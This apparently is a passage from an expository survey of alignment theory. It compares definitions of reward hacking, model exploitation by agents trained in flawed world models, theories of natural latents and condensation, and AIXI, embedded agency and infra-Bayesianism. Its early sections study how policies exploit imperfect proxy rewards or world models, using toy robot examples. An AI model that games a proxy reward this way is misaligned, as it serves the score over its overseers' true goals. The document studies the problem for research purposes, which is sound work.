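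Reporting only the best run is a case of regressional Goodhart. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 equally good runs will score about 1.9 points too high on average. The vocabulary also can't fully replace a definition that mentions policies. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe for a robot that chooses rooms deterministically but unsafe for one that can choose at random, although the evaluator is the same. Both Akhbari and the survey measure the problem by the gap between the score and true quality, but a score that is always 5 points too high has a gap of 5 and still ranks policies correctly.

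### Rivals, complements and renamings

Skalse's definition, the base-policy definition and the shortfall from the optimum are rival definitions of "reward hacking" because they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same proxy. Their theorems don't conflict, since each concerns a different property, and giving the three properties separate names would end most of the dispute. The remaining disagreement would be a practical one about whether developers should worry about every possible reversal or only about ending up worse off than before.

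The four variants of Goodhart's law complement all three definitions by describing causes. Karwowski's geometry complements Skalse's theorems, which show that a reversal exists but not when training will reach it. Wang and Huang's model covers one cause, the neglect of unmeasured qualities, which *EvalSafetyGap* lists alongside the exploitation of learned rewards, tests and the surrounding software. The base-policy approach addresses how far a policy may safely move, and Marklund's theorems add how much information a proxy needs.

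Much of the rest renames existing ideas. Wang and Huang's main theorem passes the recovery test only in reverse, since it follows from the older economic theory rather than implying it, and it fails the asymmetry test because economists could already express it. Their point about tools goes somewhat beyond that theory. The compression hypothesis restates Goodhart's law in information-theoretic terms, and it fails the exclusion test until someone names a result that would contradict it. Akhbari's categories partly rename the regressional and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law.

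None of the four 2026 frameworks recovers either of Skalse's theorems. Marklund's comes closest to being a new theory because it rules out a safe proxy with too little information, a result the older definitions cannot express. Skalse's definition does best on the test of use. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* applies it to a current training method, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a similar impossibility result from a theory that also covers an agent's mistaken beliefs about the world.

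## A theory covering both reward hacking and flawed world models

An agent with the right reward can still choose badly if it wrongly predicts the results of its actions. Many agents train in a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the next state after each action. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom entirely inside such a simulation. An agent trained this way can easily find policies that score well in the simulation but fail in the real game, a problem researchers call model exploitation. These policies usually fail because they lead to states unlike those in the simulation's training data.

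*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation by analogy with reward hacking and derives the impossibility of avoiding either from a single theorem.

### The right reward and the wrong model

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a day of gentle work and 2 for a day of fast work, with a discount factor of 0.9. A fast day has a 20% chance of breaking the robot for good, but the robot's world model puts the chance at 5%. The two simplest policies then have these values:

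| | Always gentle | Always fast |
|---|---|---|
| In reality | 10 | 7.1 |
| In the world model | 10 | 13.8 |

The robot will work fast and break down early. The paper defines two transition models (rules giving the probability of each next state) as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking, with transition models in place of rewards.

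The definition concerns rankings, whereas researchers usually judge a world model by how accurately it predicts. These standards can give different results. If the robot's model estimated the chance of breaking at 30%, it would undervalue fast work at 5.4 points but still rank gentle work first. If the true chance were 12% and the model estimated 10%, the error would be much smaller, but the model would wrongly rank fast work first, because fast work is better only when the chance is below one in nine, or about 11%.

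### Why the 2022 proof does not carry over

The old argument applies unchanged to agents that can remember a coin toss. An agent that tosses a coin at the start and then follows one of two policies gets the average of the two policies' values under any transition model, just as it does under any reward.

The harder case is an agent whose action probabilities depend only on its current state. The 2022 proof represents policies as points in the space of visit counts, where policies of equal value under a given reward lie on a flat surface. If two rewards have differently tilted surfaces through the same policy, some nearby policy lies above one surface and below the other, so the rewards rank those two policies in opposite order.

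Changing the transition model moves the points, because the same policy then has different visit counts. The robot that always works fast gets 3.6 discounted days of work in reality and 6.9 in its model. Another obstacle is that value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. If a fast day earns 3 points, the policy's value is halfway between its values at 2 and 4 points. But always working fast is worth 20 if the chance of breaking is 0 and 7.1 if it is 20%. At 10% it is worth 10.5, well below the average of those two values, 13.6.

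Transition probabilities also have to be nonnegative and add up to 1, while a reward can be any number. The proof of Skalse and colleagues' second theorem, which is about finite sets of policies, gradually changes a reward into its negative, but the negative of a transition model isn't a valid transition model.

### Comparing slopes

The paper gets around these obstacles by looking at how value depends on the policy. Let *x* be the probability that the robot works fast on any given day, and *q* the chance that a fast day breaks it. Its value *J* is its expected points today plus 0.9 times the chance that it survives times *J* again:

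*J* = (1 + *x*) + 0.9(1 − *qx*)*J*, so *J* = (1 + *x*)/(0.1 + 0.9*qx*)

This is a rational function of *x*, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The same is true in any finite MDP, because each state has an equation like this one, and solving the equations together gives a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Changing the reward or the transition model changes the coefficients, but the function remains rational.

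Rational functions are smooth, so they have a gradient, the direction in which value rises fastest. Also, if two rational functions are equal throughout a small region, they are equal everywhere both are defined. The paper uses these properties to prove two lemmas.

The first lemma is that a reversed pair exists if some small change to a policy raises one value and lowers the other. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. The real value rises by 2 per unit of the first and 1 per unit of the second, while the modelled value rises by 1 and 2 respectively. Raising the first probability slightly and lowering the second by the same amount then increases the real value and decreases the modelled one. Such a change exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions, including opposite ones.

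The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way everywhere in some region. By the second lemma, the two value functions then rank all policies identically. This needs proof because functions whose gradients point the same way don't, in general, rank points identically. For example, two hills can have their summits in the same place, with one steeper on its east side and the other on its west. Both hills rise in the same direction at every point on an east-west line through the summit, but a point to the east can be higher than a point to the west on one hill and lower on the other.

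Value functions can't disagree in this way. Under any one transition model, policies of equal value form a flat slice, without gaps, through the solid of possible visit counts, so we can move between any two of them without changing the value. If a second value function's gradient always points in the same direction as the first's, its value doesn't change along that path either, so the two functions have the same ties and the same ranking.

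Together the lemmas prove the main theorem. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, and to any two value functions that each distinguish between some policies in that set. The two functions either rank the whole set identically or reverse at least one pair of policies. The 2022 theorem about rewards follows when both functions use the same transition model, and the theorem about model exploitation follows when both use the same reward. As stated, the theorem also covers an agent that has both the wrong reward and the wrong model.

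The paper's title is slightly too strong, since a model that assigns a 30% chance of breaking is imperfect but not exploitable. An imperfect model is much less likely to avoid being exploitable in an environment with many states, because it would have to order every trade-off between them correctly. As with the 2022 result, considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove the problem, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find a reversed pair.

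### From exploitation to hacking, but not back

The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation yields a case of reward hacking in the real environment. The proof builds a second reward by subtracting the better policy's visit counts from the worse policy's. For the robot, this reward gives 3.6 points for each fast day, 6.4 for each day spent broken, and −10 for each gentle day. Always working fast then scores about 54 and always working gently scores −100, even though always working gently is the better policy under the true reward.

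This result is weaker than it sounds, because multiplying the original reward by −1 would also reverse the two policies without using any information about the flawed model. A more natural counterpart in this example is a reward that gives too many points for speed. If a fast day earned 3 points, always working fast would be worth 10.7 in reality and the robot would make the same mistake.

But some flawed models rank policies in a way that no reward can fully reproduce. Suppose a robot mops or dusts one of two rooms each day and gets a point whenever it mops. Its model assumes a coin toss picks each day's room, but in reality today's chore determines tomorrow's room. Under the model, a policy's value depends only on the sum of its mopping probabilities in the two rooms. In the real house, policies with the same sum divide their time between the rooms differently, and no reward ranks all policies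 by that sum.

A two-action counterexample shows that the converse is false. In it, one reward gives a robot a point each time it presses a red button, and the other gives a point each time it presses a blue one. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing red is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and the values are swapped for always pressing blue. The two rewards are therefore hackable. But no mistake about where the presses lead can reverse the ranking of the two policies under either reward, because only the choice of button matters.

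The counterexample works because it compares only these two policies. If the robot could also press red in one room and blue in another, its score would depend on how long it spent in each room, and a flawed model could mislead the robot.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues' second theorem guarantees a useful safe proxy for any finite set of policies. The matching guarantee for transition models would be that some pair of models ranks the policies differently without reversing the order of any two policies. This fails in some obvious cases, such as a discount factor of 0, where future rewards don't count and so each policy has the same value under every model.

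It also fails in less obvious cases. Suppose a robot gets a point for dusting in the attic or mopping in the kitchen, and is equally likely to start in either room. It can follow one of three policies, which are always doing the right job for the room, always doing the wrong one, and always dusting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first is worth 10 and the second 0. The third is worth between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on the transition model, because the robot starts in the attic half the time and in the kitchen the other half. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so there are no two models that rank them differently without reversing a pair.

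The paper introduces this result by stating that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", but the example doesn't support this. Since all models agree about the three policies, none of them can be exploited. The guarantee that an imperfect but safe model exists does fail here, because every model is safe. The paper leaves open which conditions on a task and a finite set of policies would restore the guarantee, and suggests that there are probably no simple ones.

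### The missing condition

The paper identifies a gap in the 2022 guarantee, discovered while checking whether the guarantee would transfer. Skalse and colleagues required only that the finite set contain two policies with different visit counts. But with exactly two policies, a reward can only rank the first higher, rank the second higher, or tie them. A tie makes the reward useless, so every useful reward either agrees completely with the true one or reverses it. The theorem therefore fails for two-policy sets, the smallest it was supposed to cover.

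The same thing happens whenever the policies' visit counts lie on one line. Suppose a robot has three policies, which clean the attic with probability 0, ½ or 1 each day and otherwise clean the kitchen, with the same rewards every day. The middle policy's value is always the average of the other two, so any reward that gives two of the policies equal value gives all three equal value.

The error was in counting dimensions. The original proof needs a path from the true reward to its negative that avoids rewards that give every policy the same value. According to the proof, these rewards have at least two dimensions fewer than the space of all rewards, so a path can go around them. But when the policies' visit counts lie on a line, these rewards have only one dimension fewer and divide the space in two, so any such path must cross them. The corrected theorem excludes this case, and the rest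 of the proof stands. The correction hardly affects the most important application, to all deterministic policies, because their visit counts lie on a line only in an environment with one state and two actions.

### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Small reversals may not matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues suggested ignoring reversals in which the true values differ by less than some amount ε. The 2026 paper develops a similar idea for transition models. It calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank a pair of policies in opposite orders and the policies' values differ by more than ε under each model.

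Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each day it works and chooses between two ladders every morning. One is sound, and the other has a 1% chance of ending the robot's working life each time it is used. The robot's model mixes up the two ladders, so the robot always uses the faulty one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected return is 10 for always using the sound ladder and 9.17 for always using the faulty one, so the robot loses 0.83. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 and about 50, so the robot loses about half its possible reward from the same 1% error.

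The paper turns this into a limit on planning. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest amount by which the two models can disagree about the probability of any event at the next step. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead count. The two models cannot be ε-exploitable, whichever policies the agent can choose from, if the effective horizon is at most

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

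With ε = 1 and an error of 1%, H is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% raises H to 101, so planning about ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. Examples like the one with the ladders show that no horizon longer than H is safe for every pair of models with a given error. For particular pairs, though, the limit can be far stricter than necessary. In one of the paper's examples with γ = 0.9, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the theorem could rule out only reversals above 8.79.

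Engineers already use a similar rule of thumb, and the survey *World Models* (2026) lists short simulated runs as a common way to keep errors from accumulating. The theorem supports the intuition but not the exact practice, because it limits the discount factor, not the length of a simulation. It is also hard to apply to learned models, because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, and a learned model can be almost completely wrong about states it has no data on. As δ approaches 1, the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε.

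Shortening the horizon can also hide a problem. With a discount factor of 0.5, the robot that can work gently or fast would get a true value of 3.3 from always working fast and 2 from always working gently. Its flawed model also ranks fast work first, so no exploitation occurs. But an owner who cares about the longer run, and so has a discount factor of 0.9, still loses when the robot breaks.

### Applying the six tests to the combined theory

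The theory recovers the first theorem of 2022 without implicitly assuming it, though the derivation still depends partly on the older work. According to the paper, the proof uses only the fact that value is rational, but the second lemma also relies on the gapless slices and on a result of Skalse and colleagues that matches policies with visit counts. The theory doesn't recover the second theorem, which the paper corrects by repairing the old proof.

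The new theory passes the test of reach because it establishes when flawed transition models can mislead an agent, which the 2022 theorems left open. It also passes the test of asymmetry. The older definition can't compare two transition models because it only compares rewards within one fixed environment, and the mopping example shows that translating a wrong model into a wrong reward can lose part of the model's ranking. The new theory therefore generalizes the 2022 impossibility theorem, but not everything in the 2022 paper.

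The theory also passes the exclusion test easily, because its main theorem rules out a world model that ranks some policies differently from reality without reversing the order of any two, when the set of policies is large enough. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous or partly observable environments to future work. The paper also acknowledges that a definition based on rankings alone treats a trivial reversal like a disastrous one, which ε-exploitability only partly fixes. The theory passes the correction test by supplying the condition missing from the second theorem.

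The theory has not yet been shown to be useful in practice. *RENEW* (2026), which appeared two months after it, cites the main theorem as motivation. It asks people which of several simulated runs look more realistic, then uses their answers to repair the world model where it is most uncertain. This reduced exploitation in tests on simple games and control tasks. But the method doesn't depend on the theorem, and *RENEW* shares three authors with the paper that introduced the theory.

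## Two theories of concepts: natural latents and condensation

A world model can make good predictions and still be hard for others to interpret. Suppose Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them equally well with a large neural network. The die's bias is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity used to explain observations. Natural latents and condensation are both theories of when Bob's model must contain something that matches Alice's latent variable.

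*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, which uses this example, gives two reasons for wanting to know. First, researchers who study a network's internals want to match them with things in the world that people already have concepts for, and finding a simpler circuit with the same outputs doesn't provide that match. Second, people care about their friends and trees, not the quantum fields that make them up, so an AI can pursue human goals only if it has concepts that correspond to "friend" and "tree".

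The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different kinds of minds learning about the same environment will end up with roughly the same concepts. Both theories prove that concepts must agree under certain conditions, but they don't prove the hypothesis because they don't establish how often real minds and environments meet those conditions.

### Mediation and redundancy

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example that suits both theories. A fair coin flip determines the topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen independently at random, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools.

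The topic meets the two conditions for a natural latent set out by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*:

- Mediation: the observations are independent once we know the latent variable. If we know that the topic is animals, seeing "cat" first tells us nothing about the second word.
- Redundancy: each observation determines the latent variable by itself. "Saw" alone reveals the topic.

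Suppose Alice's latent variable is the topic, and Bob makes the same predictions with some other latent variable that satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must then determine the topic. If one of its values left both topics possible, the first word could be "cat" and the second "saw". Since the words are independent given Bob's variable, that combination would sometimes occur, but it never does. Wentworth and Lorell prove this for any natural latent, and prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

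Bob's variable may contain extra information. He could use either word itself, which satisfies mediation because once we know one word, it gives no further information about the other. So if Alice wants her variable to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it has to be a function of each word alone, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

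Their conclusion assumes that Alice's variable satisfies mediation. The guarantee requires only that Alice's variable satisfy redundancy and Bob's satisfy mediation. Alice's mediation matters for translating in the other direction. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different labels.

The theorem also covers only what information a variable contains, not how hard that information is to extract. If Bob's variable were an encrypted copy of the first word, it would still determine the topic, but an interpretability researcher might never manage to read it.

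### A coin of unknown bias

In Wentworth and Lorell's main numerical example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias, meaning its probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same one. They differ mostly when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch lacks 0.058 bits of information about the first batch's majority, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias lacks at most about 0.12 bits of information about that majority.

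The example uses two variables, the majority and the bias, because neither is a good natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only about 1 bit. The bias accounts for all 3.9 bits, but its redundancy error is infinite because no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. Someone who has seen a batch would still need infinitely many digits to write it down.

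An alternative "stochastic" definition avoids this problem by requiring only that, once one batch is known, the other adds little information about the latent variable. For the bias, the second batch adds about half a bit regardless of batch size, because doubling the number of flips always shrinks the uncertainty by the same factor.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one (the kind defined earlier) whose error is at most a constant multiple of the stochastic one's. In 2025 they published a proof with a constant of 9. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of work, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They couldn't repair it, but their numerical searches suggested that the conjecture is true with a constant of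 about 1.82.

Lorell (2026) settled the question in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, using a proof written with help from language models and verified by the proof checker Lean. The proof's constant was 1,771, which readers soon reduced to 96. They also extended the result to any number of observations and found that the constant can't be below 1.948.

The theorem's constant is too large for its guarantee to be informative about Carol's coin. The bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, half a bit for each batch, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. But a variable that never changes, and so carries no information, has an error of only 3.9 bits. A constant near 2 would make the guarantee informative.

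### Filing information for unknown questions

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) starts from a different problem. *Condensation* (2025), a review by Abram Demski, illustrates the problem with clerks at an information desk who answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whichever questions come up.

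Ordinary compression would make the whole library as short as possible, but a clerk might then have to decode all of it to answer one question. Condensation instead rewards putting shared information in its own notebook. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, a notebook on differential equations saves the clerk from fetching the same material twice.

In the formal version, the questions are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The notebooks tagged with a question must together determine its answer. The score for a set of questions is the total information in the notebooks fetched, not counting anything in a notebook that a more widely tagged one already reveals. In Kirchner's example, the answer to "What are words 1 and 2?" contains 3 bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The score depends on where the topic is:

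| Filing system | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged with all three words | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

A condensation is perfect if, for any set of questions, the notebooks the clerk fetches contain no more information than the answers. Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same variables agree in a cumulative sense. For any set of questions, the notebooks whose tags include all of those questions contain the same information in both condensations.

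Sometimes no perfect condensation exists. Suppose two lights are each on or off at random, and a third is on exactly when the first two differ. Any one light carries 1 bit and any two carry 2 bits, so no two lights share information and each needs its own notebook. The clerk then fetches 3 bits for all three lights, although together they carry only 2.

Even a useful concept can score badly. If the clerk files the first three binary digits of a coin's bias under every flip, answering a question about one flip takes about 3.7 bits, although the answer contains only 1 bit. The score is much better if each question is about a batch of 1,000 flips, because the batch nearly determines those digits. Wentworth and Lorell use the same remedy when they treat 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500.

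*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes a looser standard, "almost perfect" condensation, which requires only that each latent variable be recoverable from enough of the observations it is tagged with. In the main example, each observation is the sum of two rolls from a collection of biased dice. The biases form an almost perfect condensation if there are enough observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of them. Any other almost perfect condensation that is equally well separated must contain a matching variable for each die. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that low scores imply the main conditions of the looser standard, while the converse needs a stronger assumption about recovering the latent variables.

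Eisenstat calls for examples less artificial than the dice. Images, for instance, contain structure at many overlapping scales, such as a tree and its branches, and may not meet the requirement that concepts be well separated.

Kirchner has made a first attempt to apply the score to neural networks. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, while principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with seven known concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score, well ahead of PCA. But PCA scored better on a task where GPT-2 small had to recognize which of 50 words was being repeated, because the autoencoder used a separate feature for each word. The score can therefore rank methods for reading a network, but Kirchner hasn't yet tested whether two systems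 that score well contain the same concepts.

### What translates between the theories

Any exact natural latent yields a perfect condensation. The condensation stores the latent variable in a notebook shared by every observation, and the remaining information about each observation in a separate notebook. Mediation ensures that the separate notebooks have no further information in common. Redundancy ensures that each observation already contains the latent variable, so retrieving it with any observation adds no unnecessary information.

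The reverse doesn't always work. Suppose a letter has two pages with two words on each. The letter is in English or French, and each page has its own topic. Every word reveals the language, the topic of its page and one further bit. A perfect condensation has these notebooks:

| Tagged with | Contents |
|---|---|
| All four words | Language |
| Words 1 and 2 | Topic of page 1 |
| Words 3 and 4 | Topic of page 2 |
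| Each single word | That word's own bit |

No exact natural latent exists over the four words. Only the language can be recovered from every word, and two words on the same page are still related through their topic once the language is known. The best available substitute combines the language with both topics. It makes the words independent, but recovering it takes at least one word from each page. Wentworth and Lorell's theory still applies to parts of the letter. The language is a natural latent between the two pages, and the language and a page's topic together are a natural latent between two words on that page. The theory of condensation puts all these latents into one system.

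It also recovers the result that two natural latents determine each other, because filing each of them under every observation gives two perfect condensations, which must agree. But Eisenstat's theorem about perfect condensations doesn't recover the one-sided guarantee. If Bob's only latent variable is the first of Kirchner's words, it must determine the topic, yet it makes a poor condensation because answering a question about word 2 would require retrieving all of word 1 as well.

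In the exact case, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also implies Eisenstat's. Suppose Bob has another perfect condensation of the letter. Each word must reveal the contents of the notebook he files under all four words. Words 1 and 2 are independent given the language and the topic of page 1, so those two facts determine what is in that notebook. Word 3 is independent of both facts given the language, so the language alone determines it. Swapping the roles of the two systems shows that Bob's notebook also determines the language. The same steps work for any perfect condensation. In the approximate case, the errors add up at each step, and Eisenstat's more general theorem also allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring notebooks.

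### Separate discoveries or shared assumptions

Like the three definitions of computability, natural latents and condensation start from different ideas (guaranteed translation and efficient retrieval), so their agreement is some evidence of a real concept. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory "too objective" and doubts that there is one correct way to represent things, but Eisenstat's own mathematics yields a correct set of latent variables in some cases. This is modest evidence that the result doesn't just reflect what Eisenstat hoped to find.

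The two theories are much less independent than the definitions of computability were. Both use Shannon's information theory to measure concepts, and both favor variables that make observations independent. Both start by assuming that the agents agree on a few given variables, as Demski notes in a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance* (2026). The Shallow review also lists Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat under a single agenda with one to ten full-time researchers.

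*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025), a more distant comparison from academic machine learning, proves that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing sufficiently diverse classes of data. This approach relies on differences between classes, whereas natural latents and condensation rely on information that parts of the data share. A proof that it picks out the same concepts as they do would be stronger evidence than the agreement between those two theories. For now, that agreement mostly supports the narrower conclusion that "the information these observations share" is well defined in some cases, without establishing that "tree" or "friend" is one of them.

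### Objections to universal concepts

Some critics think these theories generalize too quickly from a few toy examples to all concepts. A particular tree and the category "tree" seem to be different kinds of thing, and calling both natural latents may hide what matters about each. Other critics compare seeking a formula for good concepts to seeking one for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

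*Why Care About Natural Latents?* partly concedes the point. It describes natural latents as a low-level tool, and everyday concepts as probably more complicated structures built from several of them. That is a reasonable research plan, but until someone builds such a structure for an ordinary concept, the theorems are little evidence that the theory covers ordinary concepts. The theorems themselves still hold for any variables that meet their conditions.

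Concepts such as love and humour raise a further difficulty, because they may depend on how human minds work. An AI that predicts human behaviour has reason to represent them anyway, since the same sense of humour affects what people say in many situations, but representing them doesn't make the AI care about them.

Critics also object that physics has no single privileged level of description. Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a sealed box, where collisions soon wipe out all useful information except the total energy, the number of particles and the volume. Any observer, human or not, would then do best to track those quantities. But the entropy of a gas depends on how finely the observer groups its microscopic states, and temperature is the average energy of motion in a simple gas but something else in radiation.

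These examples are weaker than they look, because the energy of the gas doesn't depend on how anyone groups its states. A natural latent also doesn't need the same microscopic basis everywhere, since the conditions concern only what the parts of one system have in common.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the choice of observations. In the example of the letter, someone who compares the two pages finds only the language, while someone who compares two words on one page finds the language and the topic. Both are right, but their concepts differ because they divided the letter differently. Minds with other senses, or working at other scales, might divide the world in ways that people never would. The theorems can't rule this out, because they assume that both agents use the same division.

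Critics add that today's AI systems may develop similar concepts only because they all learn from human photographs and text. That would undermine the claim that every possible mind converges on the same concepts. Alignment researchers may not need that claim, though, because they want to translate concepts between people and systems trained on human data.

### Applying the six tests to theories of concepts

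Condensation partly passes the recovery test, since it yields the agreement between two natural latents but not the one-sided guarantee. It passes the reach test because it handles concepts at several levels, as in the letter. The result of the asymmetry test is mixed because a single natural latent can't represent the whole filing system, but applying Wentworth and Lorell's theorem repeatedly proves that two perfect systems agree. Condensation is therefore a richer way to describe concepts, but it doesn't yet fully generalize the older theory.

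Both theories pass the exclusion test. Two perfect condensations that disagreed would refute Eisenstat's theorem, and a latent variable that satisfied mediation without determining the topic would refute Wentworth and Lorell's. The natural abstraction hypothesis fails this test until someone specifies which minds and which concepts it covers, because its defenders can always say that a concept two minds don't share isn't natural.

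On correction, condensation exposes no error in the theory of natural latents. Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in the 2025 proof by working within the theory itself. Both theories do well on the mathematical part of the use test, because people other than their inventors have improved the constant in Lorell's theorem and connected the two versions of condensation. They do less well on prediction, because nobody has yet used either agreement theorem to predict which concepts researchers will find in a large model.

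## Theories of ideal agents: AIXI, embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism

While theories of concepts describe what an agent might know, AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, describes how an agent should act on its knowledge, whatever world it is in. AIXI is the closest thing alignment researchers have had to a single general theory of intelligent agents. Some of them now want to repair it, and others want to replace it.

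### An agent that considers every computable world

AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate, including random ones. Each gets a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule after every observation, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

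Suppose a robot has two buttons. In a "constant" environment, the left button always gives a reward, while in a "switching" environment, the left button gives a reward for the first 100 days and the right button does after that. If the switching environment takes 7 more bits to describe, AIXI starts out treating the constant one as 2⁷ = 128 times as likely. Pressing the left button for 100 days doesn't change this ratio, because the rewards are the same in both environments. If the left button gives no reward on day 101, AIXI rules out the constant environment.

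No computer could run AIXI exactly, and Hutter meant it as a standard for judging real systems. Critics object to two of its assumptions. One is that the agent stands outside its world, which can send it observations and rewards but can't damage the agent's hardware or rewrite its policy. The other is that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability.

Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among an agent's hypotheses, fails when two AIXI agents interact. Each agent is part of the other's environment, and AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that theorems that assume realizability then no longer apply.

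### Four problems under one name

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts AIXI with an agent that is part of its world. Such an agent has no clear boundary where inputs arrive. It is smaller than its environment, consists of the same kind of parts, and can reason about itself and change itself. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four areas:

- Decision theory: what does it mean to consider an action that you won't take?
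- Embedded world-models: how can an agent reason well if every model it can hold is too small to be true?
- Robust delegation: how can an agent build a smarter successor that respects its goals?
- Subsystem alignment: how can an agent keep its own parts from working against it?

In an example from decision theory, an agent knows its own source code and can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and it might prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true if the agent takes the $5. Proving the statement would lead the agent to take the $5, which would make the statement true. Löb's theorem says that if you can prove "a proof of P would make P true", you can prove P. Some agents of this kind can therefore prove the statement, and they take the $5.

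Demski and Garrabrant describe the article as an "informal survey of obstacles", but insist that the four areas belong to one concept. This has some mathematical support, because Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons more powerfully than it does. But the article doesn't give a definition of an embedded agent from which results in all four areas follow, which a unifying theory would need.

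### Repairing AIXI from within

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist, argues in the essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* that researchers should turn the informal complaints about AIXI into theorems and fix what they can within AIXI theory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies this approach to the most obvious repair, letting the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this repair would fail.

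Wyeth and Hutter show that the agent can fail even in a world that repeats each action back as the next observation. For some sequence of actions, it never becomes reliably confident of this pattern. But if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment in which the interaction never ends. Both results let an adversary choose the actions, so nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure.

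A more successful repair uses reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies them to a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993, which is to find a broad class of strategies that also contains the best strategies of Bayesian players whose beliefs range over that class. Self-reference makes this difficult because a program can obtain a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite, in which case no definite prediction can be right.

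A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it, and it may answer at random in borderline cases. For the contrary program, it answers "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half. The program's output is then also heads half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers. With this oracle, a single class can contain both every computable strategy and the Bayesian players. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if such players repeat a known game forever, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

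A program can approximate the oracle's answers as closely as you like, but it cannot determine how close its current approximation is. The players still need unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation. Reflective oracles let an agent's hypotheses include other agents like itself, but they don't help an agent much smaller than its world.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

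Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which allows hypotheses to be incomplete. In the simplest form of the theory, a hypothesis is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set includes its boundary and every mixture of its members.

Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that make those bits 0, with no constraint on the other bits. A Bayesian also has to assign probabilities to the other bits, and may do badly if no computable rule describes them. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over such sets. It can therefore learn and exploit a true pattern without modelling everything else.

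The agent judges each option by its worst expected value. For a set of distributions Ψ and a payoff *f*,

E_Ψ[*f*] = the minimum of E_μ[*f*] over all distributions μ in Ψ

Suppose a bet pays 1 if some event occurs, and the agent knows only that the event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can take the bet or a sure 0.4. The bet's lowest possible expected value is 0.3, so the agent takes the sure 0.4. A Bayesian who puts the probability at 0.5 takes the bet.

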